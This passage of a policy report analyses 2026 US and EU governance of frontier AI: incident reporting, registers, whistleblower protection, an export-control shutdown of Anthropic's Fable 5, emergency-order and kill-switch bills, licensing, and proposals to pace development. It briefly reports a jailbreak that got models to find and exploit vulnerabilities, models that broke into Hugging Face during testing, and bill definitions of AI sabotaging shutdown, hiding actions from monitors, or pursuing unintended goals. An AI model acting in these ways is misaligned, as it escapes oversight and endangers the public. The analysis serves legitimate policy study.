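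These deadlines help only if developers detect incidents. The 72 hours start only when a developer learns the relevant facts, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. To close part of this gap, OpenAI has asked California to make SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would be well suited to breaches like those in 2026, but developers should also have to report what they find.

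### Registers of developers and models

A register would show officials which frontier models exist, including those that have not appeared in an incident report. Hadfield has proposed that developers register each frontier model with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained it, how large it is and what it can do. Companies could not lawfully offer or use an unregistered model. The government would not have to approve each model first, as it would under a licensing system, but officials would have the information they need if they later decided to impose conditions.

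The American registers list companies instead of models. From January 2027, a large frontier developer in New York or Illinois must file a statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal register with a fine of $10,000 a day. California has no register, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

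An official could use a list of companies to find out whom to phone after a breach. Hadfield's model register would also show which companies had models capable of causing it. The EU's system is closer to a model register, because providers must notify the Commission of each model with systemic risk. A model register would contain valuable secrets, so it would need strong protection against theft. It would also leave out models like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach unless developers had to register models before using them internally.

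### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee may know about an incident that the company has not reported, or a danger that no reporting rule covers. SB 53 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including a missing incident report or a false statement about safety. It gives further protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if the company has broken no law.

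Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses every quarter. Illinois copied most of these rules.

LawAI considers this a real improvement, but finds large omissions:

- Contractors have no protection, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
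- The danger must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, so a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.
- A cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify, however large it is.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages and a court order.

It is also unclear who is a covered employee. The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the reporting part, and includes theft of weights that causes only property loss, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. The broader definition helps security staff who guard the weights argue that they are covered. It also means an employee may be responsible for preventing an incident that the company does not have to report.

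Narrow reporting duties also weaken whistleblower protection. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI had learned of the Hugging Face breach before it was announced. If SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, the engineer could not complain that it had failed to do so. To be protected, the engineer would need reason to believe that OpenAI had broken its own framework or some other law or, if they were a covered employee, that the danger was catastrophic.

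The EU's AI Office has an anonymous online tool that people who work with model providers, including contractors, can use to report violations of the AI Act. They can answer officials' follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). California's SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to the European Commission, so anonymity may matter more than legal rights to someone in San Francisco who uses the tool.

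The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection. It would probably leave the states' bans on retaliation in place, since the state rules it displaces cover developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports. But employees could no longer report violations of the displaced rules. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a separate bipartisan bill in the U.S. Senate, would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

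Departures from OpenAI helped bring that bill about. In 2024 the company threatened in its exit paperwork that departing staff would lose shares they had already earned if they criticised it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that year and refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. According to LawAI, the controversy helped convince employees and lawmakers that existing law had gaps, partly because that law mostly protects reports of illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

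Resigning is a poor substitute for protected reporting, although it lets people speak more freely. Someone who leaves loses access to the evidence and usually must still keep trade secrets, so the public tends to hear a general warning that officials cannot check. General warnings have also become easier to make while still employed. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development. Legal protection is most useful to an employee who wants to show the authorities a particular test result, which is much riskier than giving a general warning.

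## Government power to hold back or stop a model

Officials can learn from employees and incident reports that a model is dangerous, but they need legal power to act on that information. Although Congress has not passed a law for holding back or stopping frontier models, the Trump administration did both in June 2026 by applying export-control law to Anthropic and making a request to OpenAI.

A government can restrict a model through licensing, voluntary review, an emergency order or a court injunction. These differ in who must act first, who must prove their case, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

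| Procedure | Who acts first | Who bears the burden of proof | The model's status until somebody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before release | The developer applies | The developer, who must show that the model is safe enough | Unavailable |
| Voluntary pre-release review | The developer offers access | Nobody | Up to the developer |
| Emergency order | The government issues the order | The government, but often only after the order takes effect | Restricted |
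| Court injunction | The government asks a judge | The government, before any restriction | Available |

The last column matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose a tester reports that a newly released model can help users break into banks, and experts need three weeks to check the claim. If the government issues an emergency order, the public may lose access to a harmless model during that time, but if it must first convince a judge, a dangerous model may stay online.

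### Executive Order 14409

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required AI companies to give the government their safety test results. Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's approach. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

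A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early. The government's access period comes before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

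The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. On the day the order was signed, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of when to release.

This freedom means the review may miss the models that most need it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

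### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter immediately required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality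 in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because nobody can yet make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

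Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same things. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report can check it. If it is right, the shutdown did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used a different model.

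On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. DW reports, from a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. The company also promised the government more early access to future models and their safeguards.

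Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department took its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Officials can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. They have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

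Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is a poor basis for the letter, which also covers users who pose no such risk, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable to write a spreadsheet formula.

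A more basic difficulty is that both provisions concern exports, and Anthropic had not sent its model abroad. When a user in Toronto typed a question and received an answer, the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The regulations do treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Commerce therefore needed to show that answering a user's question releases the model.

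The Commerce Department's past statements suggest that it lacks the power to control remote access to a model. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside export control if the customer receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule did not count merely potential access to technology as a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

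One of the two main arguments for the department's position is that a foreign company could acquire some of the technology through distillation, without seeing the weights. But a skilled engineer can also work backwards from an ordinary program to something like its source code, and the regulations still exclude such programs from deemed exports.

The other argument is that the model's answers may count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable writes instructions for operating a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might qualify, and the user has certainly received them. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But it would justify controls only on certain answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole without naming any controlled item that they helped to make.

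Commerce has the weaker case on ordinary access. Its case for controlling the weights, which are the technology itself, would be much stronger, but that control would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them, and no customer would have lost access to Fable.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the case may be moot and the court may never rule on that question.

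### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies instead of launching it openly as planned. The government had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* attributes the change to concerns in two White House offices, and says the administration wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and foreign governments could use the model.

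*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI proposed customers and officials responded. The framework promised by the executive order did not exist yet, so there were no published criteria for approving a customer. The company's own tests had put the strongest version, Sol, below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack.

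OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the limited release as a short-term step and objects to making it the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

This review covered who could buy the model but not OpenAI's internal use of Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

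### Whether the June measures amount to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps together created a licensing system that Congress never approved. The government was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could get early access and when the public could have it. The executive order disclaimed licensing, but ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked, in Conner's view because it had seen what happened to a company that resisted.

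Some people closer to the administration agree with the Center for American Progress, which usually opposes Trump. Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said that since Mythos the United States had run an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Critics also worry that officials could use unpublished criteria to favour some companies. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

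The government has a reasonable reply. The review is optional, and OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary. Officials believed that a dangerous capability was already in public use. They say they asked for a fix first, and they had no law designed for such cases. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to fear that foreign intelligence services would use them. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. Even Conner allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

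The word "licensing" is accurate for Anthropic. From 12 to 30 June it needed a government licence to serve foreign customers, and it could not serve domestic customers without also serving foreign ones. The letter took effect as fast as an emergency order, but it left Anthropic to seek permission, as a licence applicant must. Whether the word fits OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, but its executives had good reason to think that Commerce would then send them a letter too. How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to the next developer that declines, and that developer will have little guidance because the framework is unpublished.

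The government reportedly had no plan to control other models with similar cyber abilities, which is harder for it to explain. If the danger came from those abilities, the same rule should have applied to every model that had them.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Secretary of Commerce an explicit power to suspend or restrict a frontier model. It could cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The procedure has four stages:

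1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
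3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. A final order issued on 14 April would lapse on 13 July unless renewed. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so an order could last for years if the Secretary kept finding an imminent risk.

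An order could be much narrower than the June letter, applying only to certain users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would have to state what would end it and, where a fix was possible, describe the fix. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy within three days of issuing the order, answer within 14 days any request to lift it, and lift it once the danger had passed. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and an individual who wilfully disobeyed could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

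The checks are weakest at the start. An officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, so the department would be judging its own order. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, which in the example is more than six weeks after the developer lost its model. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a non-constitutional claim that it had been unlawful might never reach a judge. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, but only to decide whether it was lawful and reasonable, and the order would normally stay in force during the review.

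The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems to respond directly to the June letter, but a determined official could probably avoid it. It covers only actions based at least in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Commerce based the letter on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Commerce could send the same letter again and say it was trying to prevent diversion rather than catastrophe. A court would then have to determine Commerce's real reason. Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to any order that restricts public access to a model because of what the model can do.

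### Anthropic's draft bill and the AI Kill Switch Act

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which nobody has introduced in Congress, the Commerce Department could stop a model only if a federal judge in Washington, D.C., agreed, according to Baker Botts's summary. No other federal agency could suspend one. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

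This proposal, drafted by the company that received the June letter, would protect developers better than the FRONTIER Act. It need not be much slower, since federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours when the government shows that waiting would cause serious harm. But officials would need convincing evidence from the start. That evidence may be classified or only a few hours old, and few judges know how to assess it. An unsure judge would probably leave the model online.

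The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, suspend access or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps in proportion to an incident. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu complains that in June the government had no options between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown. He compares the proposed power to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars.

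The recall comparison fits the bill's text closely, perhaps more closely than its sponsors intend. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" *has occurred*. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
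- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and the bill sets no expiry date for it. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

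Both bills were in the House in September, when Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

### How each procedure would have handled Fable 5

The FRONTIER Act might not have applied to Fable 5. Its emergency power covers only models above the compute threshold, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it. If Fable 5 was too, the Secretary could not have issued an order.

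If Fable was above the threshold, the result would have depended on whose account of the bypass was right. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Fable's help might have met this requirement if the bypass opened up abilities that only Fable had, as Sacks's account implies, but not if Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit.

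The Secretary would not have had to settle this on 12 June, because a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order. Such an order might still have stopped Anthropic's model that evening, but the company would normally have had a chance to fix the problem first. It would also have received the government's evidence if it asked for a hearing, and the Secretary would have had to specify when the order would end. A condition such as "until a classifier blocks this technique" would have given Anthropic's engineers a clear target and need not have affected Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. The actual restrictions ended after 18 days, well before a court could have reviewed a provisional order under the bill.

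Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge that a report of several vulnerabilities and one exploit pointed to a near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. On the evidence now public, it would probably have failed, and Fable would have stayed online while Anthropic worked on the classifier. That would have been the better outcome if Anthropic's tests are right, but if they are wrong, attackers could have used the bypass in the meantime.

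The Kill Switch Act would not have applied to the Fable case. Nobody had died, Fable had not resisted a shutdown, and it had done only what Amazon's researchers asked. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both this case and the Hugging Face breach. The bill may not cover the breach either, because the breach began in a structured test. The Secretary could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models left their controlled environment, but the bill should say so. To cover a case like Fable, the bill would also need to let the Secretary act on a credible risk.

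A voluntary review could have found the bypass before release but could not have kept Fable off the market. The United States government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. A licensing agency's examiners would have had much the same evidence and might well have approved Fable. If they had, the agency would have needed the power to suspend the licence three days later.

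### Full licensing

Under full licensing, nobody could release a frontier model until the government had approved it, and release would be delayed while officials were unsure. The United States regulates new medicines and airliners this way. A drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner's design before it carries passengers.

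The great advantage of licensing is that a careless developer cannot avoid review. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about its model, and lets officials act before anyone is hurt. Anderljung and colleagues proposed reserving licences for activities where there is evidence of large-scale danger, and the models of 2026 come much closer to meeting that standard than those of 2023 did.

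But models differ from medicines and aircraft in ways that weaken the comparison. A model can gain abilities after release, while a pill's chemistry stays the same after approval. Engineers understand most of the ways a wing can fail, but examiners have no trial that can show a model is safe in every use. A licence to release a model would also not cover internal use, which the review of GPT-5.6 missed too. To cover it, the government would have to license training or internal use as well, which would give officials a say over ordinary research.

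Delay would be harmful because new models replace old ones so quickly. Between early 2023 and September 2026, the lead on one index of capability changed about once every seven weeks. A 90-day review would last almost twice that long. If every American model had to wait, no American company would fall behind another, but foreign competitors would not have to wait, and users, including some who protect hospitals and power grids from hackers, would get each improvement three months late.

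Examiners would also make mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models submitted are too dangerous to release, and that examiners correctly identify 90 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the safe ones. On average, they would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models they blocked would be safe. They would also approve one dangerous model for every 200 submitted. Stricter examiners would approve fewer dangerous models but block even more safe ones. Officials tend to prefer that error because the public blames them for allowing a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful product.

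These errors matter less if the government can correct them. If officials wrongly approve a model that runs only on its developer's servers, it may cause some harm, but officials can still order the developer to switch it off, as Anthropic did within hours.

A government cannot undo a mistaken approval once the developer has published the model's weights. The weights are an ordinary computer file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model offline and pass the file on, and the developer has no way to find the copies. An emergency order could make the developer stop distributing the file and might lead large websites to delete it, but it could not remove the copies on private computers.

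The pending bills do little about models whose weights have been published. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights appears to fall outside it, although the Secretary could update the definition.

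The case for requiring a licence is therefore strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model clearly more capable than any whose weights are already public. For hosted models, early testing and a well-designed emergency power would address many of the same dangers with less delay. Even a narrow licence for weights would burden researchers and poorer companies, which rely on open models, and it would not stop a developer in another country from publishing an equally capable model.

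## Limits on the pace of development and agreements between countries

A licence or an emergency order applies to one model at a time. During 2026, a growing number of legislators and AI company employees and executives argued that governments should also limit how quickly models improve, because AI now does much of the work of improving them.

People who want to limit the pace of development worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes it as a range of activities. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without any human taking part or understanding the work. Amodei thinks AI cannot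 do this yet but may be able to soon.

Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

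### Why the pace matters as well as the model

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build one generation of its models, and each new model cuts the time needed for the next by 20 percent. The second generation takes 96 days, the third 77 and the tenth 16. Ten generations would take 536 days, compared with 1,200 at the original pace. In general, if the first generation takes *T* days and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took, *n* generations take *T*(1 − *r*^*n*)/(1 − *r*) days.

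Real development may not speed up like this, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is, and Kapoor and colleagues are wary of such forecasts. But if it does, reviewing models one by one will stop working. Evaluators who need six weeks to study a model could keep up with the early generations, but by the time they finished with the tenth, the developer would have built four more.

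In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the first large public appeal on this point. In the open letter, they asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They requested the means to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He had concluded that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to catch up. The Hugging Face breach also worried him because a more capable system behaving the same way could do far more damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The heads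 of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within days.

Three proposals now set out how a limit might work. None is law, and only the Sanders-Casar ban is a bill.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Amodei's November essay proposes that a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" should not help to improve future frontier models until a set period has passed. Congress would initially set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time, people could still study the model, and the law would not stop the developer from selling it.

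Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and exempts safety research from it. It also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, which let it move staff to security and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

How much a wait slows a developer depends on what its researchers can do in the meantime. They still have the previous model, and can go on collecting data and running experiments. Let *T* be the normal length of a generation, *w* the wait, and *s* the speed of research during the wait as a fraction of its speed with the new model. Researchers get through *ws* days' worth of work while they wait, so the generation takes

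*w* + (*T* − *ws*) = *T* + *w*(1 − *s*) days.

If each generation of models takes 120 days to develop, a 60-day wait lengthens that to at most 180 days, and only if all useful work stops during the wait. If research continues at half speed during the wait, each generation takes 150 days.

| Wait | No useful work meanwhile | Work at half speed | Work at 90 percent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 127 days | 121 days |
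| 60 days | 180 days | 150 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 165 days | 129 days |

The right-hand column describes a new model that is barely better at AI research than the old one. In that case, the wait hardly slows development. It slows development most when the new model is a much better researcher, which is when self-improvement is most dangerous. The wait would also have a larger effect as cycles got shorter. If the normal cycle fell to 20 days, a 60-day wait could stretch it to 80, four times as long. For this reason, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

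The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect with a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes a 60- to 90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. In the median result, AI fully automates AI research about two months later than it would without the wait, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day rule, if the company always followed it, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks adds only two or three days of delay, because other research continues. These figures come from wide distributions and depend on contested assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the ranking of the measures is plausible.

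A company that wanted to get round the rule would probably start by exploiting the word "significantly", releasing ten small upgrades instead of one large one and arguing that none was significant. It could also use an unfinished model for research before training officially ended and the waiting period began. The exemption for safety work is also easy to abuse, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. To count small upgrades together, officials would need a standard test of improvement since the last model that had completed the waiting period. They would also need somebody inside the company who could see which models its researchers were using. Amodei's plan includes evaluators with employee-like access, and without them officials would largely have to trust companies to observe the waiting period.

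### Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, by The Next Web, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

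A waiting period ends on a known date whether or not safety has improved. Under OpenAI's design, progress stops at the limit until someone judges the safeguards adequate, however long that takes. This ties the delay to safety, but the result depends heavily on who makes the judgment. Companies that judged one another's safeguards would have a common interest in being lenient, and rivals that agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law. Amodei has acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

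Limiting the pace of development also requires a way to measure progress. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, but using it would in effect exempt reinforcement learning. A company could also decline to join an agreement to limit the pace.

Amodei's fifth principle is a similar limit with the force of law. Government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This would cover companies that would not join voluntarily, but officials would still have to judge what counts as a matching improvement. Lifland considers disputes over such judgments unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is immature. He prefers to cap the computing power that a company may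 use for AI research. Officials can count chips even when experts disagree about safety, but a company could try to evade the cap by passing off research as ordinary service to customers, which runs on the same chips.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban the most capable systems. It would also impose a pause on models trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

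*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A model that was only as good as people at most office work might therefore count, although the term usually means AI well beyond human ability. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

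The bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate such research. If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. However, Casar has said that it would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reassures users of existing chatbots.

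A new cabinet department would enforce these rules. Developers would submit plans before starting work on an advanced model and need final approval before deploying it. The department could have a dangerous system modified, disconnected from the internet or destroyed. Individuals who broke the law, even through recklessness, could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

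The bill leaves gaps in coverage despite its heavy penalties. A developer could avoid the pause by training efficiently enough to stay under 10^25 operations. It could also test less thoroughly for forbidden abilities, since a model breaks the rule by displaying them. Several narrower models working together might do what the bill forbids any one of them to do, unless the department treated them as a single system. The work could also move abroad, which is why the bill would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

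The bill remains in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement that some Republicans might support. President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

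### Objections to slowing down, and to slowing down too little

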